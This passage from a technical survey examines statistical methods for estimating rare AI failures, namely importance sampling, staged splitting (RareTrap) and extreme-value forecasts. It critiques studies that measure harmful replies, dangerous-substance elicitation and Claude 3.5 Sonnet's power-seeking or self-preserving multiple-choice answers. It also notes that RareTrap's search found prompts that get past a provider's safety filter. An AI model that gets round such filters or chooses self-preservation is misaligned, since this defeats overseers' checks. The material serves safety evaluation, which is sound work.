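If one leak does turn up, its weight is about 0.067, 400 times that of a deleted file, and the estimate jumps to about 0.00018. The estimates are therefore right on average, but most are too low, which is more dangerous in a safety test than being too high.

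Yang and colleagues point out that observed weights can't show whether the proposal covers failures nobody has observed. The rollouts that add most to $\chi^2$ are the ones the proposal rarely produces, so an estimate of $\chi^2$ is least reliable when coverage is worst. Other methods can miss failures in a similar way. Yang and colleagues also tested a rival method that searches for failures by repeatedly rewriting the ends of earlier outputs. It found no failures for the events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, and they warn that such a search can still pass its standard convergence checks.

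An evaluator can partly address this by checking failures from other sources, such as user reports or manual testing, because the likelihood ratio can be calculated for any transcript, even one the proposal did not generate. A reported leak with a weight 400 times that of the other failures would expose the gap in the proposal's coverage. It also helps to use two proposals made in different ways. If their estimates differ widely, at least one proposal has missed something. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both may have missed the same thing.

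### Harmful replies from five language models

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the same five open models and 313 harmful queries they had used in their direct tests. The queries contained no jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1, and replies scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

| Model | Queries with a harmful reply, one most-likely reply each | Queries with at least one harmful reply, 10,000 random replies each |
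|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of replies sampled per query can change which model looks safer. With few replies, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 it gave them to more.

For each model, the researchers chose one proposal using a tenth of the queries, then used it for all the queries. The choice is a compromise because a proposal that fails more often also tends to differ more from the original model, which makes the weights more uneven. For all five models, the chosen proposal had a lower error than the alternatives they tried.

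They then drew 1,000 replies per query from the proposal and compared the estimates with the direct ones. Most agreed closely, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than direct sampling. Even 500 replies from the proposal revealed a nonzero risk on more queries than 1,000 direct replies did.

The researchers also tested two models on innocent queries, 20 designed to invite flattery and 20 designed to invite made-up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling for every number of replies. Its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two behaviours.

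### How much the comparison proves

The weakest part of this evidence is the direct sampling it uses as a reference. When the probability of a harmful reply is 0.0001, a sample of 10,000 direct replies contains one harmful reply on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. Angell and colleagues left out every query whose direct sample contained no harmful replies. For Olmo-3-7B, this removed 82% of the queries and left about 56.

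Leaving out queries with no harmful replies also distorts the remaining references. Among queries with a true probability of 0.0001, the average reference for those that stay in the comparison is about 0.00016. A query with a true probability of 0.00001 stays in only 10% of the time, and its reference is then at least ten times too high. The exclusion could also hide serious overestimates. If importance sampling gave 0.001 for a query with no harmful replies in 10,000, the estimate would almost certainly be too high, but the comparison would not include it.

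The researchers acknowledge that their references are noisy for rare failures, but the footnote illustrating this contains a misprint. For a reference of 0.001, or ten harmful replies in 10,000, it gives a 95% interval from 0.00048 to 0.00018. The upper end should be 0.0018. For a single harmful reply in 10,000, the exact interval runs from 0.0000025 to 0.00056, a more than 200-fold range.

The comparison therefore supports the method well for probabilities around 0.001 and above, but only weakly for rarer failures. Angell and colleagues say that 500 replies are enough to estimate probabilities on the order of 0.0001. If each reply is as informative as 20 sampled directly, 500 replies are equivalent to 10,000 direct ones, and the relative error at that probability is about 100%. An error of that size still allows the estimate to suggest an order of magnitude, but is too large to show that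 one model fails half as often as another.

The judge's mistakes also distort the estimate more than in direct sampling. In the earlier example with a failure probability of 0.0001, the proposal produces harmless replies 70% of the time, and their average weight is about 1.4. If the judge wrongly flags one of them in a test of 500, the estimate rises by almost 0.003, about 29 times the true failure probability. A given rate of false alarms adds the same amount on average as in direct sampling, but here the error comes in a few large jumps. People should therefore read the flagged replies with the largest weights before trusting an estimate.

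The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside evaluators of commercial models often lack. The experiments covered single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering. To test agents, an evaluator would also need an environment where failures do no real damage, because a useful proposal might fail in a third of its runs.

### Rewritten queries and a forecast

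Reducing the compute needed for each estimate made it practical to study how much a query's wording matters. Angell and colleagues used another language model, Grok-3, to reword each query 25 times without trying to make it more effective. Grok-3 returned refusals for four of the 313 queries, which left 309 queries and 7,725 rewordings.

Small changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one query to Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 0.19 with the most harmful rewording. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from users who ask the same thing in their own words.

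Choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the worst case, so the researchers also sampled directly from the rewordings that looked worst. They did this for 100 queries, sampling 100 replies to each wording.

| Model | Queries with a harmful reply, original wording | Queries with a harmful reply, most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

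These fresh replies are good evidence that the large differences are real, but the lowest estimates are less trustworthy. For one original query the estimate was $5 \times 10^{-12}$, which is too small for any direct test to check. An estimate that low may only mean that sampling from the proposal produced harmful replies the target would almost never give, and missed the harmful replies it is more likely to give.

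The researchers then used the estimates to forecast the risk from new queries. If a share $s$ of the evaluated queries have a failure probability above some threshold, the chance that at least one of $m$ new queries also exceeds it is $1 - (1-s)^m$, the same formula as for at least one failure in repeated runs. They tested this by randomly assigning 30% of the rewordings to an evaluation set and 70% to a simulated deployment. The forecasts matched the deployment set well.

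This test was easier than a real deployment would be. With a random split, there is about a 96% chance that every one of the 309 queries had at least one rewording in the evaluation set, so the forecast covered new wordings of familiar queries. A harder test would keep all 25 rewordings of a query on the same side of the split. The estimates on both sides also came from importance sampling. If the proposal missed some kind of harmful reply, it probably missed it on both sides, and the forecast would still look accurate.

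### Events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues avoided noisy references by choosing events whose probabilities they could calculate precisely. Most of their 319 events were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in a short text. An ordinary rollout will almost never contain a very rare token, but at each step the model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. Adding up the rare token's probability at every step until it appears gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that it appears at all. For instance, a ten-step rollout with a probability of $10^{-10}$ at each step contributes $10^{-9}$.

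With about a million rollouts, this method measured probabilities near one in a billion with a relative error of around 1%. Counting occurrences directly would have taken about 100 billion rollouts to reach an error of 10%. The method works less well for combinations of several tokens and does not cover events defined by a profanity score. The reference values for the rarest of those events had errors of up to 17.7%.

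The researchers made a separate proposal for each event and measured how many rollouts it took to estimate the event's probability to within a factor of ten in 95% of repeated tests. The table shows averages for single-token events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million.

| Model and length of text | Rollouts from the proposal | Direct rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million |
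| GPT-2 Small, 30 tokens | 255 | 77 million |
| GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million |
| Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 1,445 | 135 million |

These counts leave out the computation needed to make the proposal. Even with it included, importance sampling on GPT-2 Small was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events in this range.

For more common events, making a proposal can take more time than it saves. For 10-token texts on GPT-2 Small, making one proposal took as long as about 46,000 direct rollouts. By the rule of three, direct sampling needs about $3/p$ rollouts to meet the same standard, so it was faster for events more common than about 1 in 15,000. Angell and colleagues could justify importance sampling for more common failures because they used one proposal per model for all 313 queries.

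The estimates can also still be far off. With 128 rollouts per estimate, 95% of GPT-2 Small estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were, on average, within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability. That is a factor of about 16 in either direction, so an event with a true probability of 1 in 100 million could be estimated at anywhere from 1 in 1.6 billion to 1 in 6 million. Such an estimate is useful for deciding whether a failure is likely during a large deployment, but not for comparing two similar models.

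The researchers measured error in orders of magnitude because squared error penalises low estimates too lightly. An estimate of zero has a squared relative error of only 1, while an estimate ten times too high has one of 81. Parulekar and Liu (2026) raise the same concern in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They study the chance that a random input makes a small model choose a particular token, and report that importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that produces the rarest tokens, so it returns zero. Their scoring rule gives a finite score to an estimate of zero and lets the evaluator decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. This choice affects which method ranks first, since a heavy penalty on underestimates can favour a method that tends to overestimate. For severe failures, it seems right to penalise underestimates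 heavily.

Yang and colleagues' results are the strongest evidence that importance sampling can reach very rare events, but the events were simple and the models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The texts had at most 50 tokens, whereas an agent's transcript can have many thousands, and the weights become more uneven with every token. It is also much easier to raise the probability of a single token than that of a long chain of actions that ends in a deleted backup. Even combinations of tokens were harder than single tokens. Including the compute used for the proposal, the largest saving was a factor of 35 for three tokens in a fixed order and 11 for three tokens in any order.

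### Why one proposal does not suit every measure

A proposal designed for one failure can give poor estimates of everything else, which undermines the main advantage of scoring one set of rollouts in many ways. The ideal proposal is the extreme case because all its rollouts fail. They contain no information about the other 99.99% of the target's runs, so they cannot be used to estimate the target's mean loss.

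A less extreme proposal can still make the estimated mean unreliable. Suppose an evaluator designs a proposal to make an agent delete backups. The agent also sends a wrong payment in one run out of 1,000. Each wrong payment takes 50 hours to sort out, so wrong payments add 0.05 hours to the agent's mean loss. If they occur in only one run out of 100,000 under the proposal, each of these runs has a weight of 100 and counts as a loss of 5,000 hours. Wrong payments then add 100 times as much variance to the estimated mean as they would in direct sampling. A test with 10,000 rollouts from the proposal has about a 90% chance of containing no wrong payments.

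Tail measures can have the same problem, because a proposal that mostly produces losses above 100 hours may produce few between 10 and 100. Financial analysts face this problem when they need the probability of exceeding many different loss thresholds. *Uniformly Efficient Simulation for Extremes of Gaussian Random Fields* (2017) addresses it with one proposal that stays efficient over a range of cases, but the method relies on a precise mathematical model of the outcomes, which nobody has for an AI agent.

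Even a small change in the definition of failure can make estimates less accurate. Yang and colleagues used a proposal designed for one token to estimate the probabilities of five related events. The error was lowest for the original event and grew when they also counted other tokens or required additional ones. Partly for this reason, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid separate proposals in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their method generates all text with the original model but spends more effort on promising partial replies, so an evaluator can reuse the same samples when the definition changes.

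### Mixing in rollouts from the target

An evaluator who uses a proposal can limit the damage by drawing some rollouts from the target itself. Before each rollout, the evaluator picks the target with probability $a$ and the proposal otherwise. The weight of a rollout is then

$$w(\tau) = \frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{a\,P_\pi(\tau) + (1-a)\,P_q(\tau)} \le \frac{1}{a}.$$

The cap holds because the denominator is at least $a P_\pi(\tau)$. As with pooled rollouts, the evaluator must calculate each rollout's probability under both policies.

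He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, show what the cap guarantees. For any quantity with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$ under the target, the variance of the estimated mean from $n$ rollouts is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2 + (1-a)\,m^2}{a\,n}.$$

In the example with wrong payments, setting $a = 0.5$ reduces their weight from 100 to about 2, so they add only about twice as much variance to the estimated mean as in direct sampling. However, fewer rollouts then contain the failure for which the evaluator designed the proposal. If the proposal alone has $r = 0.3$ and $\chi^2 = 2$, the relative error with 500 rollouts rises from 13% to at most 19%, which seems a small increase to accept for a usable mean.

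The best value of $a$ depends on how good the proposal is. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) notes that a value close to 1 brings the method back to direct sampling and wastes a good proposal. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) gives a bound for proposals learned from data. As the share drawn from a safe distribution grows, one part of the bound shrinks and another grows, so a more accurate proposal needs a smaller safe share.

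The cap on a rollout's weight holds only if the evaluator picks one model for the whole rollout. Angell and colleagues instead mix the two models at every token. The proposal can then produce anything the target can, but this caps only the ratio for each token, and a rollout's weight is the product of these ratios. Suppose $a = 0.5$ and the altered model gives each token 80% of the probability that the target gives it. Each ratio is then $1/0.9$, so a rollout of 200 tokens has a weight of about 1.4 billion, whereas its weight could not exceed 2 if the evaluator picked one model for the whole rollout.

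Even with weights capped at 2, estimates of very rare failures can be unreliable. When $p$ is 0.0001, a single failed rollout with a weight of 2 in a test of 500 adds 0.004 to the estimate, which is 40 times the true value. The method is guaranteed to do roughly as well as direct sampling with a share $a$ of the rollouts, but this helps little when direct sampling would almost never find the failure.

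The evaluator can cover several rare failures by mixing the target with a separate proposal for each. For example, a test of 2,000 rollouts could take 500 from the target and 500 from each of three proposals, one each for deleted backups, wrong payments and leaked passwords. The denominator of the weight is then the average of a rollout's probabilities under all four distributions. Drawing exactly 500 rollouts from each distribution, instead of picking a distribution at random for every rollout, can reduce the variance and never increases it.

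He and Owen prove that such a mixture can be nearly as good as its best proposal policy for every quantity at once. Their method reduces noise by using averages the evaluator already knows. For example, the ratio of each proposal's probability for a rollout to the mixture's averages exactly 1. With the best such correction, each estimate's variance is no larger than if the evaluator had used only the 500 rollouts from the proposal that best suits that quantity. In practice the evaluator has to estimate the correction from the data, which adds little error in large samples.

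If each proposal has $r = 0.3$ and $\chi^2 = 2$ for its own failure, all three failure probabilities have a relative error of at most about 13%. The estimates of the mean and of the chance of exceeding any given loss are at least as accurate as they would be from 500 direct rollouts. All of these estimates can come from the same 2,000 rollouts.

The mixture gives much less protection against a kind of failure that nobody anticipated. All three proposals may miss it, in which case only the 500 target rollouts are likely to reveal it. If none of those 500 shows it, its probability could still be as high as 0.6%.

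## Intermediate thresholds and extrapolation beyond the sample

Importance sampling needs a proposal that fails often and in the right ways, and an evaluator may not know how to build one. The evaluator can instead approach failure in stages, starting each stage from the worst rollouts of the previous one. Earthquake engineers call this subset simulation, and many statisticians call it multilevel splitting. *Point Process-based Monte Carlo estimation* (Walter, 2014) traces the idea to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris.

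### Reaching failures in stages

Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, describes the standard procedure. With 1,000 rollouts per stage, it works like this:

1. Run the policy 1,000 times and sort the rollouts by severity.
2. Keep the worst 100. The first threshold lies halfway between the 100th and 101st worst severities.
3. Change the random inputs of each surviving rollout slightly and run the policy again. These inputs might be the prompt, details of a simulated environment, or the random numbers that determine which tokens a model picks. If the new rollout is still above the threshold, keep it. Otherwise, count the old one again. Nine such steps from each survivor bring the total back to 1,000.
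4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the current rollouts are real failures.

The changes in step 3 follow a rule that preserves the original probabilities of the inputs, so each stage samples from the policy's own rollouts, restricted to those above the threshold. The failure probability is then a product of conditional probabilities. If three stages each keep a tenth and 400 of the final 1,000 rollouts fail, the estimate is

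$$\hat p = 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times \frac{400}{1{,}000} = 0.0004 .$$

The first stage takes 1,000 runs and each later one takes 900, for a total of 3,700.

Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*, give the relative error of one factor. Adding the squared errors of all the factors gives approximately

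$$\text{relative error}^2 \approx \sum_j \frac{1-p_j}{n\,p_j}\,(1+\gamma_j),$$

where $p_j$ is the conditional probability at stage $j$ and $\gamma_j$ measures how strongly the rollouts in that stage resemble each other. If they were all independent, every $\gamma_j$ would be 0. The three factors of 0.1 would then contribute 0.009 each and the last factor 0.0015, for a relative error of 17%. Direct sampling with 3,700 rollouts would find one or two failures and have a relative error of 82%. It would need about 88,000 rollouts to reach 17%.

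Keeping a smaller fraction at each stage means fewer stages but a noisier estimate at each one. Zuev and colleagues found that keeping anything from 10% to 30% is about equally efficient, and *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) uses the same range.

### Correlated rollouts

The 17% is optimistic because each new rollout is a modified copy of an old one. If $\gamma$ is 3 in every stage after the first, the 1,000 rollouts in each of those stages give only as much precision as 250 independent ones, and the relative error rises to 29%. Small changes produce near-copies, while large changes often produce rollouts that fall below the threshold, in which case the old rollout is kept. Zuev and colleagues recommend adjusting the size of the changes until 30% to 50% of them are accepted.

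The loss of accuracy can be much larger when there are many stages. Zuev tested the method on a problem with a known answer, the probability that 1,000 independent standard normal draws add up to more than 200. This is about 1 in 8 billion. Over 100 repetitions with roughly 30,000 samples each, the average estimate was close to the truth, but individual estimates had a relative spread of 74%, compared with the 17% that the formula gives for independent samples. Even if all ten samples in every chain had been identical, the formula would give only about 52%, so samples in different chains were probably correlated too. Zuev and colleagues warn that the formula does not account for this possibility.

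Direct sampling would still have been hopeless here, since 30,000 samples would almost certainly contain no failures. But repeating the whole procedure several times from scratch and reporting how much the answers differ is safer than quoting the formula's error for independent samples as the real one. The method also has a small bias, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and, according to *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020), seems negligible next to the random error.

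### The whole loss distribution from one staged run

A staged run can also provide the mean, VaR and CVaR if the evaluator keeps the milder rollouts from each stage. *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* (2025) divides the rollouts into bins between successive thresholds and weights each bin by its probability. In the example, each of the 900 rollouts below the first threshold represents 1/1,000 of all outcomes. Each rollout in the next bin represents a tenth as much, and so on.

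Suppose severity is measured in hours of repair work, the three thresholds are 3, 12 and 60 hours, and a loss above 100 hours counts as a failure.

| Loss | Rollouts | Weight of each | Total weight | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 hours | 900 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 to 12 hours | 900 | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 6 |
| 12 to 60 hours | 900 | 0.00001 | 0.009 | 25 |
| Above 60 hours | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 110 |

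The weights sum to 1. Multiplying the last two columns and summing gives a mean of about 1.3 hours. The last two bins make up the worst 1% of outcomes, so the CVaR at $\beta = 0.01$ is $(0.009 \times 25 + 0.001 \times 110)/0.01 = 33.5$ hours. At $\beta = 0.001$ it is 110 hours. About four of 3,700 direct rollouts would fall in the worst 0.1%.

Intermediate thresholds help less with estimating the mean. Only the first 1,000 rollouts describe ordinary behaviour, so for light-tailed losses 3,700 direct rollouts would usually estimate the mean more accurately. For heavy-tailed losses, thresholds can help more. Walter studies an idealised version that replaces one rollout at a time and never stops raising the threshold. Its estimate of the mean can have finite variance even when the loss itself does not, as with the Pareto distribution with $\lambda = 1.5$ discussed earlier. Walter also proves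 that its variance with $N$ starting rollouts is never larger than that of $N$ direct rollouts, but each starting rollout leads to many more, so the two methods do not use the same total number of rollouts.

### The severity score must lead towards failure

Staged sampling needs a graded severity score. With pass/fail scores, all 1,000 rollouts in the first stage would probably pass, leaving no worst tenth to keep. Coarse grades cause a milder problem. If 300 rollouts tie for the highest grade, no threshold separates exactly 100 of them.

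The score must also rise as runs get closer to the failures of interest. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* notes that the standard algorithm can search in the wrong direction if the intermediate regions do not gradually take the shape of the failure region. Suppose an agent deletes a backup in 1 run out of 5,000 and leaks a password equally often. Runs that end in a deleted backup usually resemble runs that delete a few files, so the stages lead towards them. Password leaks have no such milder version. The first 1,000 runs have an 82% chance of containing no leak, in which case the later stages will mostly explore variations on deleted files. The estimate will then be close to 0.0002, half the true value, even though every stage appears to have gone well.

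For this agent, separate searches, each with its own score, would be better. The score for leaks might measure how close the agent came to sending private data, for example by counting how many of the necessary steps it took.

### RareTrap

RareTrap, which Eshra and colleagues released in September 2026, applies subset simulation to language models through their ordinary interfaces, without access to their internals. The main difficulty is making the small changes that step 3 requires, because text is made of discrete tokens. RareTrap therefore starts from 200 random numbers drawn from a bell curve. A fixed formula turns them into 40 points in the space where a small helper model represents its tokens, and the token nearest to each point becomes part of the prompt. A small change in the numbers changes only some of the tokens.

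The researchers measured two behaviours that can waste computing resources, responses of at least 20,000 tokens and extreme repetition. They measured repetition by how few of a response's two-, three- and four-token sequences were distinct. They tested ten open-weight models for both behaviours and two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for long responses.

The minimum of 200 evaluations that Eshra and colleagues report for RareTrap comes from tests that ended before staging began, so it does not measure the benefit of staging. RareTrap first draws 200 ordinary samples and stops if at least 20 show the behaviour, which happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models. Phi-4-reasoning, for instance, exceeded 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts. The tests that used stages took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations.

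| Model | Behaviour | Helper model | Estimated probability | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Long response | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.0 | 200 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | Long response | Itself | 0.545 | 200 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | Long response | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0093 | 2,800 |
| GPT-5.4 | Long response | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0131 | 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | Long response | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.00034 | 3,700 |
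| Qwen3-14B | Repetition | Itself | 0.00041 | 3,700 |

The last row closely matches the worked example, with three completed stages and 410 hits in the final 1,000. Its relative error is therefore at least about 17%.

The stages also showed how the models failed. When GPT-5.4 reached the limit, hidden reasoning had nearly always used up the budget, so the user would have received no answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts but only about 30% by the fourth stage, because the search moved towards prompts that passed the filter.

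To check the estimates, the researchers repeated four of the tests five times each and compared the results with direct sampling. In all four, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. The researchers claim accuracy only over the range of probabilities that these comparisons cover, which seems right.

The probabilities describe RareTrap's own prompts, which are strings of tokens that few users would type. Changing the helper model changes the prompts, and for Nemotron Nano 9B this cut the estimate from 0.545 to 0.0093. Eshra and colleagues state that the results do not estimate how common the behaviours are in deployment. Readers can still use the probabilities to compare how well two models handle strange input, provided the helper model is the same.

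### Rare tokens in small transformers

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu tested multilevel splitting on much rarer events. They used trained one-, two- and four-layer transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The event was a random input making the model choose a particular token, as in their comparison with importance sampling.

Their method works with activations, the internal numbers from which a model calculates its next token, rather than with text. Severity is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so the event occurs when severity rises above zero. At each stage, the method discards the activations with the lowest severity, copies the rest and changes the copies slightly. A probability distribution fitted to real activations keeps the changed copies plausible.

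Earlier researchers had obtained reference probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Parulekar and Liu compared their estimates with these references for 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They developed the method on four types of random input and finalised it before testing it on four others.

At the bottom of this range, a probability of 1 in a billion produces only about four hits in 4.3 billion inputs, so the reference value has a relative error of about 48%. The methods' errors were much larger, with a spread across tokens of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. Splitting had less overall bias than the strongest competing method, which tended to overestimate, but splitting's errors varied more from token to token. Splitting generally did best unless the scoring rule penalised underestimates heavily.

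The worst underestimates probably come from the fitted distribution. The splitting procedure estimates how often the event occurs under that distribution, which may have thinner tails than the real activations. Some of the extreme activations it finds may also correspond to no possible text. More rollouts would fix neither problem. The results show that splitting can give nonzero estimates for very rare events, but the tests used tiny models and single tokens.

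### Extending the tail with a formula

Staged sampling requires new runs. If an evaluator has only a fixed set of losses, another option is to fit a curve to the worst of them and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima and tails, suggests which curve to use. For a wide range of distributions, the amount by which losses exceed a high threshold $u$ approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

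$$P(L > u + y \mid L > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale of the excesses and $\xi$ sets how heavy the tail is. When $\xi$ is 0, the formula becomes the exponential curve $e^{-y/\sigma}$. A positive $\xi$ gives a heavy tail like that of the Pareto distribution with $\lambda = 1/\xi$, and a negative $\xi$ means losses have a maximum.

Let $p_u$ be the share of rollouts above $u$. Multiplying the formula by $p_u$, setting the result equal to $\beta$ and solving for the loss gives

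$$\mathrm{VaR}_\beta = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\beta}{p_u}\right)^{-\xi} - 1\right].$$

The average excess beyond any higher threshold $v$ is $(\sigma + \xi(v-u))/(1-\xi)$. Setting $v$ to VaR and adding VaR itself gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta = \frac{\mathrm{VaR}_\beta + \sigma - \xi u}{1 - \xi}, \qquad \xi < 1.$$

If $\xi$ is 1 or more, CVaR is infinite. The formulas apply when $\beta$ is no larger than $p_u$.

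Suppose 100 of 1,000 rollouts lose more than 10 hours, and the best fit to their excesses has $\xi = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$. With 100 excesses, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.12, so we cannot confidently rule out values of 0 or 0.4. The table shows the CVaR for all three values of $\xi$, with $\sigma$ adjusted for each.

| $\xi$ | $\sigma$ | CVaR at β = 0.01 | CVaR at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
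| 0 | 5.8 | 29 hours | 43 hours |
| 0.2 | 5 | 35 hours | 64 hours |
| 0.4 | 4.2 | 43 hours | 110 hours |

The three fits differ by a factor of 1.5 at $\beta = 0.01$, where the sample has ten rollouts in the tail, and by a factor of 2.6 at $\beta = 0.001$, where it has one. Raising $u$ makes the theoretical approximation more accurate but leaves fewer losses to fit, so an evaluator should try several thresholds and report the range of results.

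### Forecasts from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory to forecast how the risk of a harmful reply grows with the number of queries. Each reply is either harmful or not, so if a test produces no harmful replies, all its results are the same and no curve can be fitted to them. They therefore used each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to that query is harmful. Two queries that were both refused may have different elicitation probabilities, such as 1 in a million and 1 in a thousand.

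They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$ and can take any value. They then assume that the share of queries with a score above $x$ falls exponentially when $x$ is large:

$$\ln P(\psi > x) \approx b - c\,x .$$

This is the case $\xi = 0$ of the generalised Pareto distribution, applied to scores instead of losses. Fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test gives $b$ and $c$. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is then $(b + \ln n)/c$. Converting it back into a probability $p_n$ gives a power law:

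$$-\ln p_n = e^{-b/c}\, n^{-1/c}.$$

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. The magnitude of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, and under the law it shrinks by the same factor of two thirds for every tenfold increase in queries. For one query in 100,000 it would be about 1.8, giving a probability of 0.017. If the one-in-100 figure had been $10^{-5}$ instead, the forecast would have been 0.003. A fit to ten queries can easily be off by that much.

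Jones and colleagues argue for this law partly by analogy. A language model's error falls as a power of the amount of computation used in training, and they reason that trying more queries is a similar kind of optimisation. Extreme value theory alone would also allow two other types of tail.

Their main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, all meant to extract information about it. The researchers fitted the law to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, up to 900 times as many. They compared these forecasts with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

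| Forecast | Average error, top-ten fit | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1.7 means a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 50. The top-ten fit underestimated the highest probability in 34% of forecasts and the bell curve in 72%, which makes the bell curve more dangerous.

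In their summary for Anthropic, where most of them work, Jones and colleagues emphasise the better result that 86% of their forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within one order of magnitude. Across all test sizes the share was 72%. If that 72% and the average error of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore usually informative but occasionally very wrong, and users can't tell from a single forecast which case applies.

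Most of these results also rely on proxies for harm. The proxy that took the least compute was the probability of one specific sentence containing the dangerous information, which leaves out every other way of saying the same thing. Another was the probability of a key word given the start of that sentence, which assumes that an attacker can write the beginning of the model's reply. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 full replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the highest probability would exceed one half. But a reply can contain the key word without giving usable instructions.

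The researchers also studied whether different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. When none of the tested system prompts had pushed the probability above one half, which is when a forecast would be most useful, the errors were closer, at 0.14 and 0.18. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it would do as an agent.

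In another application, the forecasts helped choose which of two models to use for writing attack queries on a fixed budget. The choice was correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two differed by more than two orders of magnitude.

Every test drew the later queries from the same source as the earlier ones, so the errors do not reflect any change in what users ask. This approach reaches further than the forecast by Angell and colleagues, which covers only probabilities that some tested query has already exceeded. But applying the approach to billions of queries would mean extrapolating several orders of magnitude beyond what the researchers could check.

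### When a new kind of failure appears

A fitted tail describes only the kinds of failure that produced the observed losses. Suppose an agent's ordinary mistakes exceed 10 hours in a tenth of runs, with exponential excesses averaging 5 hours. In one run out of 10,000, the agent also deletes a backup and loses 1,000 hours. About 90% of tests with 1,000 runs will contain no such deletion. In those tests, the fit will look excellent but give a CVaR of about 38 hours at $\beta = 0.001$, when the true value is about 135 hours.

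If a deleted backup does appear, its loss of 1,000 hours among 99 small ones makes the whole tail look heavy, so the fitted curve predicts losses of 200 or 500 hours that neither kind of mistake produces. Modelling the two kinds separately would be better.

In RareTrap's results with Qwen3-14B as its own helper model, a tenth of responses were longer than 440 tokens and a hundredth were longer than 645. An exponential tail through these two points puts the chance of a response over 20,000 tokens at about 1 in $10^{96}$, and a Pareto tail puts it at about 1 in 100 billion. Eshra and colleagues estimated the actual chance as 1 in 300. A third of the responses that passed 645 tokens reached 20,000, probably because the model was stuck in a loop until it hit the length limit.

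An evaluator can test a fit by applying it to a random tenth of the rollouts and comparing its forecast with the rest. With 1,000 prompts, this check would probably have revealed the loops in Qwen3-14B, because the other 900 prompts have a 95% chance of containing at least one loop. The check cannot reveal a kind of failure that does not occur in any of the 1,000.

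## When test rollouts differ from deployment

The confidence intervals in earlier sections cover only sampling error, the chance variation from running a policy a limited number of times. Suppose a policy fails in 1,000 of a million test runs. The 95% interval for its failure rate is 0.094% to 0.106%. If the policy fails twice as often with real users, the interval is still correct for the test, but the failure rate in deployment is 0.2%. More test runs would only narrow the interval around the test failure rate.

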